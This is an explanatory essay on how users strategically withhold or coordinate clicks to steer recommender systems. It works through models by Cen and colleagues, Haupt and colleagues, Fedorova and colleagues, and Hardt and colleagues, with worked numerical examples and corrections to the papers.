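### Ten films

Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with five horror films and five comedies. The user likes four of the horror films and one of the comedies. They gain 1 by clicking on a film they like and lose 1 by clicking on one they dislike, while the platform gains 1 from any click. The platform has three models of the user, who clicks only on horror in the first, only on comedies in the second, and on both in the third. Suppose that in each model the user clicks on 80 percent of the films in their chosen genres. The platform recommends films in proportion to its estimate of how likely the user is to click on them, apart from a small share that it picks at random to keep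 learning.

A naive user clicks on all five films they like. Their first horror click rules out "comedy only", because a comedy-only user never clicks on horror, and their first comedy click rules out "horror only". That leaves "anything", which makes all ten films equally promising, so the feed is half horror and half comedy. The user likes four of the five horror films and one of the five comedies, so they like half of the feed.

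A strategic user never clicks on comedies, so "horror only" is never ruled out and becomes more likely each time the user ignores one. Someone who clicks only on horror always ignores a comedy, while someone who clicks on anything ignores one only 20 percent of the time. Each ignored comedy therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "horror only" by five. If the odds start even, they reach 3,125 to 1 after five comedies. Apart from the random recommendations, the feed becomes all horror, and the user likes 80 percent of it.

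| The user clicks on | The platform settles on | Feed | Share of the feed the user clicks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every film they like | "Anything" | Half horror, half comedy | 50 percent |
| Only the horror films they like | "Horror only" | All horror | 80 percent |
| Only the comedy they like | "Comedy only" | All comedy | 20 percent |

This user loses very little in the long run by holding back. They miss out only when the comedy they like turns up, which hardly ever happens once the feed is nearly all horror.

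The user has a reason to hold back only because their tastes don't fit the platform's categories. If they liked nothing but horror, honest clicks would already get them an all-horror feed. If they liked the same share of each genre, a feed of one genre would be no better than a mixture. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give the example of a driver who learns that Uber assumes each driver prefers one kind of ride, in the slides for a 2023 talk, *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trustworthy Data-Driven Algorithms*. A driver who likes both long and short rides has much the same problem as a horror fan with a favourite comedy.

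### Why the platform gains too

The platform also does better with the strategic user, since it gets 80 clicks per hundred recommendations instead of 50. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting strategic behaviour never reduces the platform's clicks, whatever algorithm and user models it commits to. A naive user clicks only on films they like, so their payoff equals the platform's. A strategic user departs from naive behaviour only if it raises their own payoff. And the platform's payoff is never lower than the user's, because the platform counts every click as a gain while the user subtracts clicks on films they dislike. Therefore

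platform (strategic) ≥ user (strategic) ≥ user (naive) = platform (naive).

This result depends on how closely the user's interests match the platform's. It always holds if their payoffs are identical. The paper extends it to cases where each response earns the platform a fixed amount whatever the item, and the user gains that amount on items they like and loses it on items they dislike. The extension also seems to require that an ignored item earns the platform nothing, though the paper doesn't state this. Otherwise the naive user's payoff would not equal the platform's, and the argument would fail.

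The platform can end up worse off when its interests conflict more sharply with the user's. In Shirali's model, for example, a user who steers the feed from ten-minute tempting videos to five-minute rewarding ones halves the viewing time the platform is trying to maximize.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) studies a similar problem, in which a robot learns a goal by watching a person who may be simply pursuing the goal or trying to teach it. The paper proves that, if the person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's actions literally always does better than one that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. For a platform whose interests match its users', taking clicks at face value would therefore be the safer mistake, at least for the feed it is running now.

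### What the log gets wrong

The platform now shows the user a good feed, but its model of the user is wrong. In its log, the user clicks on 80 percent of horror films and no comedies, exactly as the "horror only" model predicts. If clicks didn't affect later recommendations, the user would click on one comedy in five. More data won't reveal the mistake, because the user ignores every comedy that appears.

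The slides quote a real person who does something similar. This person avoids certain stories on Google News because they fear being "bombarded with similar articles", and reads them in an untracked browser instead. Google's record of the tracked visits would suggest no interest in those stories.

The mistake starts to matter when the platform considers a different feed. Suppose it plans to show everyone equal numbers of horror films and comedies, whatever they click on. From its log, it predicts 40 clicks per hundred recommendations, all on horror. The user actually makes 50, because clicks no longer affect the feed and there is no reason to hold back.

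Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can lead a platform to the wrong decision. Their proof needs only four horror films, four comedies, and a user who likes three of the horror films and two of the comedies. This user, too, does best by clicking only on horror, and clicks on 75 percent of the resulting feed. The platform then considers demoting toxic films, which are the three horror films the user likes and the two comedies they dislike.

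Suppose the demotion removes these films almost entirely. The "horror only" feed would then show almost nothing but the one horror film this user dislikes, and the "comedy only" feed almost nothing but the two comedies they like. The strategic user would start clicking only on comedies and would like nearly everything they saw.

The platform can't predict this from its log. Its user models treat all horror films alike, so it still expects clicks on about 75 percent of them. It expects total clicks to drop slightly, because fewer of its random recommendations will be horror. It would therefore reject a change that would raise clicks to nearly 100 percent of the feed.

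This is an extreme case, since Cen and colleagues chose the toxic films to produce it. The predicted drop is also only a fraction of a percentage point if 2 percent of recommendations are random. More importantly, the result assumes that the platform learns about the user from scratch after the change. If it kept its old probabilities, the earlier horror clicks would have permanently ruled out "comedy only". The user's best option would then be to pass for someone who clicks on anything, and they would like two-thirds of the feed. The platform's prediction would still be wrong, but it would now be too high, and the platform would be right to reject the change.

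A more general theorem shows that crude categories are not the only cause of such errors. It gives the platform user models detailed enough to approximate any behaviour, and assumes that every item always has some chance of appearing and that small changes in the mix of items can change the platform's payoff. Even then, there is some user, and some new algorithm as close to the old one as one likes, for which the prediction is badly wrong. Let ζ be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs that the platform could predict under the new algorithm. Suppose also that the variance of its payoff always lies between α and β. Then the error is at least

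√(ζ² − 4(β − α)),

minus an amount that can be as small as one likes. If the variance hardly changes, so that α and β are nearly equal, the error is about as large as the whole gap.

The user in the proof is almost indifferent between two strategies, one of which earns the platform much more than the other. A slight change in the algorithm is enough to change which one they choose. This user is rather strange, because they want the platform's payoff to be as far as possible from some fixed number, in either direction. But ordinary people could also be nearly indifferent between two ways of using an app, and small changes to the algorithm might then greatly change what they do.

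Naive users don't cause this problem. As the platform's user models become more detailed, its error in predicting these users' responses to a new algorithm shrinks towards zero, provided the new algorithm gives similar recommendations to users it classifies as similar. Cen and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that people can trust enough to respond to naively.

### How a better-fitting model can make the feed worse

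A platform might hope to understand strategic users better by adding user models. Cen and colleagues prove that this can reduce its payoff.

For example, suppose that of the ten films, the user likes only two of the horror films and one comedy. If they click honestly, they get a mixed feed and like 30 percent of it. By clicking only on horror, they get an all-horror feed and like 40 percent of it. Suppose also that the platform's three user models now click on 99.99 percent of the films of their kind, and that the platform adds a fourth model, which clicks on half of all films regardless of genre.

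If each film appears once, the strategic user clicks on two horror films and ignores the other eight. Under the "horror only" model, this behaviour has a probability of about one in a trillion, because a true horror fan would almost never ignore three horror films. Under the new model, the probability is about one in a thousand, so the platform settles on the new model. But the new model doesn't distinguish between horror and comedy, so the feed becomes mixed again.

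To pass for a horror fan, the user would now have to click on nearly every horror film, including the three they dislike, and that isn't worth it. They go back to clicking honestly, and the share of the feed they click on falls from 40 to 30 percent. (The printed proof states one condition the wrong way round. The new user model has to ignore films more often than the old ones do, not less often.)

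With a naive user, the platform would have shown a mixed feed and had a 30 percent click rate both before and after the change. In this example, the extra user model therefore removes only the platform's gain from strategic behaviour.

The general theorem assumes that adding user models never hurts the platform if the user's behaviour stays the same, and that each item has a single response that gives the platform its highest payoff. Even under these assumptions, adding models reduces the platform's payoff for some users. In the proof, the platform starts with only one user model, so it has nothing to learn and the user has no reason to be strategic. Adding a second model creates the risk that the platform will switch to a feed the user likes less. Because this user cares much more about which items appear than about how they respond to them, they distort their responses to keep the original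 feed, which reduces the platform's revenue or clicks.

### How much one click should count

The original ten-film example depends heavily on its user model, which gives a comedy click zero probability if the user's taste is "horror only". A single comedy click therefore rules out "horror only" for good.

Suppose instead that the platform's "horror only" model predicts clicks on 1 percent of comedies. A naive user clicks on 20 percent, which fits that prediction poorly but fits the "anything" model's prediction of 80 percent even worse. Each comedy shown now multiplies the odds in favour of "horror only" by about 1.5 on average (a geometric mean). Honest clicks therefore lead to a feed that is about 99 percent horror, and the user has almost nothing to gain by withholding clicks. If the "horror only" model predicts clicks on only one comedy in a thousand, the original result returns.

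Recommenders that represent each user as a point in a space of tastes don't have to assign users to one of three types or treat one click as proof, so the example may exaggerate how much people gain by withholding a single signal. But some TikTok users told interviewers that a single search had dominated their feeds for weeks. If they were right, TikTok can react strongly to a rare signal, and withholding one could be well worth the effort.

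More detailed user models would also remove this user's reason to hold back, because a platform that estimated interest in each film separately could recommend the four horror films and the comedy together. The slides therefore say that strategic behaviour helps a platform when its interests are close enough to the user's and its user models don't fit.

### How far ahead the user looks

Cen and colleagues assume that a strategic user cares only about the feed they eventually get. They defend this assumption by arguing that people think about how platforms use their data but don't worry much about when the consequences will arrive.

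In the ten-film example, even fairly impatient users would skip a film they like. Suppose the platform is almost sure that the user is a horror fan, and the comedy they like appears. Clicking on it is worth 1 now but reduces the average value of each later recommendation from 0.8 to 0.5, so the user should skip it if they expect at least four more recommendations. If they value each recommendation a fixed percentage less than the one before, they should skip it if that percentage is below about 23.

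Users can need more patience than this to steer the algorithm. In Shirali's model, the algorithm ends up steering users who don't look far enough ahead, even though they commit to their strategies first and the algorithm responds.

The choice of assumption matters most if a platform waits before it uses people's responses. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider someone who values each round δ times as much as the one before. They prove that if the system waits D rounds before using a response, this person will give up at most

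δ^D / (1 − δ)

in any round to influence it. With δ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05, which is far too little to make anyone skip a film worth 1. In Cen and colleagues' model the delay would have no effect, because only the final feed counts. Their assumption better describes someone who hides an interest because they expect to use an app for years, while discounting better describes someone trying to fix tonight's feed.

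### When the user is wrong about the algorithm

The least realistic assumption is that the user knows the algorithm and all the user models. In a footnote, Cen and colleagues say that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects worse, but they leave that case to future work. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests how imperfect that knowledge can be. Among participants trying to understand algorithms that did not use engagement, 44 percent thought the algorithms did use it. About half of all participants explained the algorithm with a single feature.

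Strategic behaviour may not benefit the platform when the user's folk theory is wrong. Suppose the user in the original ten-film example thinks that clicking on horror will make the feed too repetitive, so they click only on the comedy, hoping for a balance. The platform settles on "comedy only", and the user likes 20 percent of the feed instead of the 50 percent that honest clicks would have produced. The platform loses clicks too. The proof that strategic behaviour can't hurt the platform assumes that the user's strategy raises their own payoff, and a strategy based on a false theory may not.

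Wrong beliefs can also make the data more accurate, contrary to the footnote. A user who thinks the platform uses only star ratings will click on the comedy freely. They get a worse feed than a better-informed strategic user would, but the log correctly records that they click on one comedy in five.

When users can be wrong about the algorithm, how well old data predicts their behaviour under a new one depends on whether they notice the change. If the platform quietly switches to the fixed half-and-half feed, a user who hasn't noticed will go on ignoring the comedy, and the prediction of 40 clicks per hundred will be correct until they find out. A test that ends before then would make the old data look reliable. A news story about the algorithm can also change people's behaviour when the algorithm hasn't changed, much as the instructions from Cen and colleagues did in the music player experiment.

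The footnote's claim about the damage from adding user models holds, at least in the example with the fourth model. A user who doesn't know about the new model keeps ignoring the comedy even though the feed is mixed again. They click on only 20 percent of the feed, compared with 30 percent for a user who knows about the change and goes back to clicking honestly.

Keeping an algorithm secret is therefore not a reliable defence against gaming. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examine secrecy in decisions such as credit scoring, where people alter their data to get a better result but have to guess the rule. They define the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between a secret classifier and a public one, when both allow for gaming, and give a condition under which secrecy makes the classifier less accurate. Credit applicants all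 want the same decision, unlike people using a feed, but a recommender designed to allow for gaming faces a similar difficulty because it has to predict how people will act on their own theories, which may be wrong in many different ways.

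## Theory of many users: how minorities come to look more different than they are

In Cen and colleagues' game, the platform chooses its user models in advance, and users' clicks can't change them. A real recommender learns what a group likes from how its members behave. If many members hold back the same signal, the recommender misjudges what the group likes and applies the mistake to everyone who resembles them.

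Haupt and colleagues model strategic users in the 2023 workshop paper that also contains their TikTok survey. In the model, these users exaggerate whatever sets their group apart, and members of a minority may even avoid popular content they like.

### The signalling model

The platform first commits to a policy, a rule for what to recommend after each possible viewing record. It then shows random content during a cold start, and each user decides what share of each type to watch. After the cold start, the platform applies its policy to the user's record and recommends the resulting type of content from then on. Users know the policy and can influence their recommendations only through what they watch in the cold start.

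Watching a video is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to a user who dislikes it, and skipping is worth 0. The record is noisy because the number of videos a user watches varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution.

The platform's payoff is the same as the user's, so it has no reason to recommend anything the user doesn't want, and any harm must come from a misunderstanding. A naive platform assumes that people watch what they like and skip the rest. A platform that anticipates strategy knows the true mix of tastes and chooses the policy that works best once users have responded to it. Anticipating strategy can't reduce total welfare, because such a platform could always adopt the naive platform's policy.

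### A shared taste that the platform never sees

In the paper's main example, a naive platform offers majority-preferred, mainstream and niche videos. Majority users like all the majority-preferred videos, 90 percent of the mainstream ones and none of the niche ones. Minority users like none of the majority-preferred videos and 90 percent of each of the other two types. The cold start offers each user one video on average, equally likely to be of any type, and later recommendations count twice as much as the cold start.

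The example as printed contains two mistakes. A sign error in the formula for the minority's size makes the minority 57 percent of users. The paper also describes minority users as watching niche videos they dislike, which gains them nothing under the stated policy. The figures below are for a minority of 45 percent.

The platform recommends niche videos to anyone who has watched a niche video or has watched nothing. Everyone else gets mainstream videos. An honest minority user has a 26 percent chance of watching at least one mainstream video and a 74 percent chance of watching no niche ones. The chance of both, which would lead the platform to mistake them for a majority user, is 19 percent. Minority users can remove this risk by skipping mainstream videos.

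| What the minority user watches | Payoff in the cold start | Chance of niche recommendations | Later payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything they like | 0.60 | 81 percent | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Only the niche videos they like | 0.30 | 100 percent | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Every niche video, including those they dislike | 0.27 | 100 percent | 1.80 | 2.07 |

The gain from skipping is small, and it would disappear if later recommendations counted less than about 1.7 times as much as the cold start. But if every minority user skips mainstream videos, the platform never records any of them watching one. It then infers that these users dislike mainstream videos, although they like 90 percent of them.

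Majority users suffer too. A platform that knew everyone's tastes would recommend mainstream videos to anyone whose record was unclear. The naive platform assumes the minority would dislike mainstream videos, so it recommends niche videos to users who watched nothing. These include about half of majority users, who never like niche videos. The average majority user gets a total of only 1.572 and can do almost nothing to raise it. Watching every mainstream video, including those they dislike, would bring it to 1.573.

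Honesty is also an equilibrium for the same population. If everyone watches what they like, even a naive platform learns that mainstream videos suit both groups, and it recommends them when it is unsure. Minority users then have no reason to skip them. They get 2.40 each, and majority users get 2.49. The exaggeration is therefore self-fulfilling. Minority users avoid mainstream videos because the platform treats watching them as a sign of belonging to the majority, and it is a sign of that only because minority users avoid them.

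### Patience and group size

Haupt and colleagues also prove, more generally, that honest viewing by everyone can't be an equilibrium if users care enough about the future. They assume that the platform recommends at least two types of content, that nobody is indifferent between those types, and that every user likes some but not all videos of each type.

To see why, suppose that everyone is honest. Because the platform's recommendations depend on what people watch, some users could improve their chances of getting their favourite type by never watching some other type. Let C be the value of that improvement if the future counts as much as the cold start, and let θ be the share of the avoided videos that the user likes. Skipping them costs at most θ, so it is worthwhile whenever

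weight on the future > θ / C.

However small C is, a sufficiently patient user will skip them.

The theorem doesn't specify how much patience this takes, and it doesn't rule out the honest equilibrium above, in which minority users like mainstream and niche videos equally. If they liked 95 percent of niche videos instead of 90, honesty would stop being an equilibrium only when the future counted about 27 times as much as the cold start.

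In the example, skipping mainstream videos helps minority users only if they make up at least about 44 percent of all users. If the minority is smaller, a user who has watched nothing probably belongs to the majority, so the platform recommends majority-preferred videos, and the minority user has missed the mainstream videos without getting better recommendations.

A minority of 5 percent does better by watching every niche video that appears, including those its members dislike. This raises each member's total from 1.067 to 1.077, but it also overstates the group's liking for niche videos. A minority of 45 percent instead hides its liking for mainstream videos, so both groups look more different from the majority than they are.

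### How members of a group harm each other

Another theorem in the paper is that, when there are two groups and one exaggerates, each member of that group would be at least as well off if the group's other members were honest.

When members of a group exaggerate, the platform comes to expect more extreme behavior from the whole group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and honest members of the first watch four niche videos on average while members of the second watch one. The platform would correctly assign someone who watched three to the first group. But if members of the first group exaggerate and watch eight on average, three becomes more typical of the second group, and the platform misclassifies an honest member of the first who watched three.

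In the example with a 45 percent minority, a minority user who skips mainstream videos gets 2.10 whether or not the others skip them. If all of them are honest instead, each gets 2.40. But no one can achieve this alone, because a user who is honest while the others exaggerate gets only 2.05.

The theorem is too general as stated, because exaggeration can also help a group. Suppose the minority is 48 percent of users, each group likes all of its own favourite videos, and both like half of the mainstream ones. In one equilibrium, minority users skip mainstream videos and get 2.33 each. If they all became honest while the majority behaved as before, they would get at most 1.78. When the whole minority skips mainstream videos, the platform can take having watched nothing as a sign that a user belongs to the minority, and it responds with niche videos. Without that sign, it shows mainstream videos,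 which the minority likes only half the time. The paper's proof assumes that honesty can only widen the set of records that the platform attributes to the group, but here honesty narrows it.

### What TikTok users describe

Some respondents to Haupt and colleagues' survey described similar behaviour. One made sure to interact with the types of content they wanted, "even if I don't really love the content of that specific video", as the 5 percent minority does with niche videos. Another was "careful to skip over videos from the 'wrong' categories".

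The answer closest to exaggerating a group identity came from a respondent asked how to get fewer makeup videos. They didn't wear makeup, and reasoned that they should be "looking at more masculine things". This person would be using a stereotype to send a signal, whether or not they enjoyed the masculine content. But the survey had set the goal, as it had in its question about sports content.

These comments show that people use, or at least think of, both kinds of distortion. They don't show that minorities distort their behaviour more than others do, which is the model's more troubling prediction. None of the published comments describes avoiding popular videos to protect a niche interest.

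### When errors favour the minority

Noisy signals can harm minorities even if everyone is honest. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a platform that wants to give each of two groups its preferred content but observes people's tastes with error. If the errors are symmetric between the groups, the minority's content gets a share of recommendations no larger than the minority's share of the population.

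For example, suppose that 10 percent of users belong to a minority. The platform measures taste on a scale where minority users are at 0 and majority users at 1, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. When a measurement is ambiguous, the user probably belongs to the majority, so the platform recommends majority content. It gives the right content to 98 percent of majority users but only 46 percent of minority users. Minority content makes up about 6 percent of recommendations.

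If the platform can identify minority users more reliably than majority users, the share of minority content can be as much as twice the minority's share of the population, or 20 percent in this example. *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (2025), Haupt's doctoral thesis, suggests that users may create this asymmetry by working to make their tastes clearer.

The 45 percent minority that skips mainstream videos does this. The platform classifies every minority user correctly but also classifies about half of majority users as minority, so nearly three-quarters of its recommendations are niche videos. Strategic behaviour can therefore give minority content more exposure while giving the platform a false picture of the minority. A platform that measured success by the amount of minority content it recommended would not detect this error.

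### Stereotypes without strategy

Minority users may be right to fear that popular content will crowd out their niche interests. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) shows that some recommenders can't recommend certain pairs of items together, whatever a user's history.

The problem affects systems that represent each user as a single point in a space of tastes. Suppose that four items lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the system recommends the two with the highest predicted affinity. A user at (a, b) has predicted affinities of a, b, −a and −b. The first and third items always have opposite scores, so someone who loves both will be recommended at most one of them, unless all four items tie. In such a model, showing more interest in one item can reduce the chance of being recommended another.

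Items end up far apart like this when people who like one tend to dislike the other. Guo and colleagues warn that this could particularly affect cultural minorities, because the majority's dislike of minority content can separate it from other things the minority enjoys. Strategic behaviour could make this worse. If minority users skip mainstream videos to protect their niche recommendations, the two types of video will look less compatible in the data than they are. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (2023) describes how existing movie recommenders stereotype atypical users and minority groups, so a minority's feed can look stereotyped even if nobody is exaggerating their tastes.

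Minority users who are honest about their tastes face the opposite risk, that the system ignores them. Fedorova and colleagues analyse a recommender that reduces users' tastes to a few dimensions. If the minority's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's, the system may discard them as unimportant. It then recommends majority users their favourite items, and honest minority users popular items they don't like. Exaggerating might keep the minority's tastes from being discarded, but the system would then learn a distorted version of them.

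### From two stages to continuous learning

Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms keep learning after the cold start. In their model, the platform never corrects an unlucky first impression, so it is worth giving up some enjoyment to avoid one. The cold start in their example is also so short that most users watch nothing during it.

Suppose the cold start offers ten videos on average instead of one, and the value of later recommendations grows in proportion. Under the same policy, the chance of mistaking an honest minority user for a majority user falls from 19 percent to about 5 percent. A user who skips mainstream videos now loses 3.0 in enjoyment and gains only 0.85. Skipping becomes worthwhile only if the future counts about seven times as much as the cold start.

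People who expect to use an app for years may well be that patient. A longer record also makes skipping useful to much smaller groups. Majority users rarely skip all of ten videos, so a minority of about 4 percent could identify itself by doing so.

Continuous learning also lets users correct the platform's mistakes. An honest minority user whom the platform has misclassified can watch the next niche video that appears, or search for one if the feed no longer shows any. Once the platform has recognized them, they may be able to watch mainstream videos freely. Haupt and colleagues rule out this last possibility by assuming that users don't remember their earlier interactions, so they can't stop skipping mainstream videos after the platform has recognized them.

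Shirali's model, in which an engagement-maximizing algorithm updates after every response, suggests that people would still hold back, though perhaps only briefly. A group's ability to steer depends on its size and on how strongly everyone else's behaviour favours the tempting content. If a group is too small to change what the algorithm shows by default, its members should refuse tempting items altogether, provided they look ahead more than

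r(rewarding) / (r(rewarding) − r(tempting))

steps, where r is the user's reward from each kind of item. With rewards of 3 and 2, that means more than three steps. If there are only two groups and the other never refuses tempting items, one refusal is enough to reveal which group a user belongs to.

In this model, a group is defined by what people want in a particular session. Someone who wants calm music while working may later want a favourite singer whose songs are too distracting for work. They would have to skip that singer at the start of a work session to keep the music calm, and might have to do so again in the next one.

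## Groups that act together to change what others are shown

About a third of respondents to Fedorova and colleagues' survey said they had chosen their signals to change what others see. One person can rarely change much this way, so people organize. Computer scientists call this algorithmic collective action, in which a group coordinates the data it supplies to change what a learning system does.

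### How one person's signals reach another

In collaborative filtering, when a listener likes a song, the system updates its estimates of both. It becomes more likely to recommend the song to people with similar tastes, and it treats whatever the listener likes next as evidence of what the song's other fans might enjoy.

The system has to estimate most ratings, because nobody responds to more than a tiny part of the catalogue. It does this by fitting a simple pattern to the ratings it has. Fedorova and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on a few missing entries. In their example, ten users could rate ten items, and two of the users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If only those two ratings out of 100 are missing, the simplest way to complete the table is to fill in zeros, and those two users get nothing they want. Extra interactions from other people can lead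 the system to fill the gaps differently.

TikTok users organized in 2020 to support Black Lives Matter, and readers on the app deliberately engaged with books by marginalized authors because they believed the algorithm was failing to promote them. People also coordinate to avoid boosting content. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) mentions social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts because sharing the posts themselves would boost them.

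In *Forget 'Subscribe'*, an article on the music trade site Hypebot, Houghton (2026) suggests that musicians post a 15-second video showing fans how to add the artist's genre to their priority topics on Instagram or TikTok. This mainly changes the fans' own feeds. Houghton also tells musicians to ask fans to save posts and send them to friends, claiming that platforms give these actions more weight than likes when choosing which artist in a genre to rank first. The claim is hard to check without the platforms' weights.

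### Rescuing a taste that the system discards

To find out when such campaigns should work, Fedorova and colleagues use their model of a recommender that can discard a minority's tastes. The recommender breaks the table of ratings into components, each a pattern of items that the same people tend to like. Each component has a singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The recommender keeps the components whose singular values are above a cutoff and discards the rest, because learning every minor pattern would take too much data.

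Suppose three majority users each rate two popular items 1, two minority users each rate one niche item 1, and every other rating is 0. The ratings table has two components, the majority's with a singular value of √6 (about 2.45) and the minority's with a singular value of √2 (about 1.41). With a cutoff of 1.5, the recommender discards the minority's component. It then estimates a rating of 0 for every item for the minority users and shows them popular items by default.

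Now suppose one majority user with no real interest in the niche item rates it 0.9. The singular values rise to about 2.54 and 1.54, so the recommender keeps both components and everyone gets something they like. The table shows that more help of this kind makes the results worse.

| Majority users who rate the niche item 0.9 | Singular values | Majority users get | Minority users get | Users who like what they get |
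|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 and 1.41 | Popular items | Popular items | 3 of 5 |
| One | 2.54 and 1.54 | Popular items | The niche item | 5 of 5 |
| Two | 2.76 and 1.41 | Popular items | Popular items | 3 of 5 |
| Three | 3.02 and 1.15 | The niche item | The niche item | 2 of 5 |

When two of the three majority users boost the niche item, the recommender starts to treat it as another item that fans of the popular items enjoy. The first component now includes the niche item, and the second component stays at 1.41 however highly the two users rate that item. When all three boost it, the recommender learns a single taste shared by everyone, in which the niche item ranks highest.

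A single booster can also rate the niche item too low or too high. A rating below about 0.73 leaves the minority's component under the cutoff. A rating above 1 keeps the component but makes the booster appear to prefer the niche item, so it shows up in their own feed.

The paper's general conditions reflect both problems. The boost b must be smaller than every majority user's top rating, so that nobody in the majority passes for a minority user. It must also satisfy

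c² < min(m², b²N + s) − b√n·V,

where c is the cutoff, N is the number of boosters, and s is the sum of the squared genuine ratings of the niche item. The majority's weakest component has singular value m, there are n popular items, and V is the highest total rating that the boosters give to any one of them. The b²N term is the strength that the boosters add. The subtracted term is a penalty for overlap between the niche item and the popular ones.

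In the example, the boost works even though the right-hand side is 2.81 − 1.27 = 1.54, well short of the required 2.25. A campaign can therefore succeed without meeting the conditions, although meeting them guarantees success.

They also suggest whom to recruit. The boosters add more than the penalty takes away only if bN is greater than √n·V. If four boosters all love the same one of four popular items and rate it 1, they cannot meet this condition at any permitted boost. If each loves a different one, V falls from 4 to 1, and a boost of 0.9 is easily enough. Boosters with varied tastes have little in common except the niche item, so the recommender is less likely to confuse it with a popular one.

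Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm for calculating a suitable boost and prove that it tolerates small errors in its inputs. But those inputs include the cutoff and the strength of the majority's tastes, which fans can only guess at, and a like button doesn't let them enter a fractional value such as 0.9. The guarantee also covers only the people who like the chosen item. Minority users with other niche tastes still get popular items.

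### What the platform gains

In this model, an effective campaign helps the platform, even though campaigners may see it as a protest against the platform. A platform that wants accurate recommendations gains because more users get what they like. A platform that seeks engagement also gains, because its payoff is the sum of all ratings, which the boosters increase. In the example, total engagement rises from 8 to 8.9.

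The engagement result follows almost directly from how the paper defines engagement. The paper counts boosting as additional activity, but a person with half an hour to spend on TikTok may watch the boosted videos instead of others. In that case, total engagement might not rise at all, and the person would find the half hour less interesting.

### Readers boosting ten books

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on a more realistic system by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to recommend young-adult books. They trained it on the records of 85,238 readers from Goodreads, a site where readers keep virtual shelves of books. The model received a reader's recent history and four books from 2015, and had to pick the two that the reader had shelved.

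The researchers then simulated a campaign for ten books by little-known authors. They took 80 percent of the training readers who had one of the 30 most-shelved books among their two correct answers, and replaced each reader's less popular answer with one of the ten target books. They also added one, three or seven earlier books by the target authors to these readers' histories, and trained a new model for each version.

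The main test covered readers who had actually shelved a target book, with popular books as the alternatives. The original model recommended the target book in 47 of 149 cases, or 32 percent. After the smallest campaign, that rose to 145 cases, or 97 percent. For one author, Matthew Crow, the number of readers who were recommended the target book rose from one in 15 to all 15. Adding seven earlier books worked no better than adding one, so the changed answers probably caused most of the increase.

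The improvement is huge, but every reader in this test wanted the target book. A model that had learned to pick those ten titles whenever they appeared would have scored just as well. To rule this out, the researchers would need to offer the books to readers who had not shelved them and see how often the model recommended them.

The campaign also made the model less accurate. The paper calls the loss minimal because the share of readers for whom the model got at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The share for whom it got both right fell further, from 66.9 percent to between 64 and 65.1 percent. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed too, but did not test any.

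### How large a group has to be

Hardt and colleagues give a more general answer to the question of size. In their model, a firm trains a classifier on data from a population, and a group makes up a share a of that population. The group's members add an agreed marker to their data, such as an unusual character in a text, and attach a label of their choice. They succeed to the extent that the trained classifier gives that label to anything with the marker. For a classifier that fits its training data as well as possible, the success rate is at least

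1 − Δξ(1 − a)/a.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the marker, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that data favours some other label. If one ordinary record in 1,000 has the marker and Δ is 1, a group needs about 1 percent of the population for a 90 percent success rate. If only one record in 100,000 has it, 0.01 percent is enough, because the group has to outweigh only the other records with the marker.

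One person still has almost no influence, because a single record is a negligible share of a large platform's data, but a fairly small group can be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on a language model that tagged freelancers' résumés with skills and was trained on 25,000 résumés. A group that inserted a rare dash character every 20 words and changed the label could control the tags with fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5 percent of the training data. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target label, and they could not reliably make that label the model's top prediction.

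The freelancers could also put the dash in the résumés they wanted the model to tag. A group promoting a song has a harder task, because it wants to change recommendations for strangers who aren't taking part.

### Fans reordering playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans promoting a new song. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest the next songs for a playlist and trained it on a million playlists made by Spotify users. Each simulated fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else. They measured amplification, which is the share of other playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans had altered.

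The effect depended heavily on where the fans put the song. Putting it at the same early position in every playlist achieved almost nothing. Small groups did best by placing it right after the least popular song in the playlist. The model learns which songs tend to follow others, and it has so few examples of what follows an obscure song that one more can determine what it recommends. Larger groups did better by placing the new song just before a popular one, where their combined playlists could outweigh the existing data.

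| Share of playlists altered | Amplification, after the least popular song | Amplification, random position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percent (about 200) | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 percent (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 4.3 |

Amplification peaked at about 25, roughly 40 times what an ordinary song with the same number of appearances received. According to Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, groups with as few as 60 playlists can achieve effects of this size. The absolute reach is smaller than these multiples suggest. When a group had 0.02 percent of playlists, an amplification of 22.8 meant the model recommended the song for about 0.5 percent of the others. With 2 percent and the popular-song strategy, amplification was about 10, which would put the song in the recommendations for a fifth of all playlists.

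Fans would need to know which songs are obscure across the whole platform. The researchers estimated this from public stream counts, and a group with 1 percent of playlists still achieved over 85 percent of the effect it would have had with complete information about song popularity.

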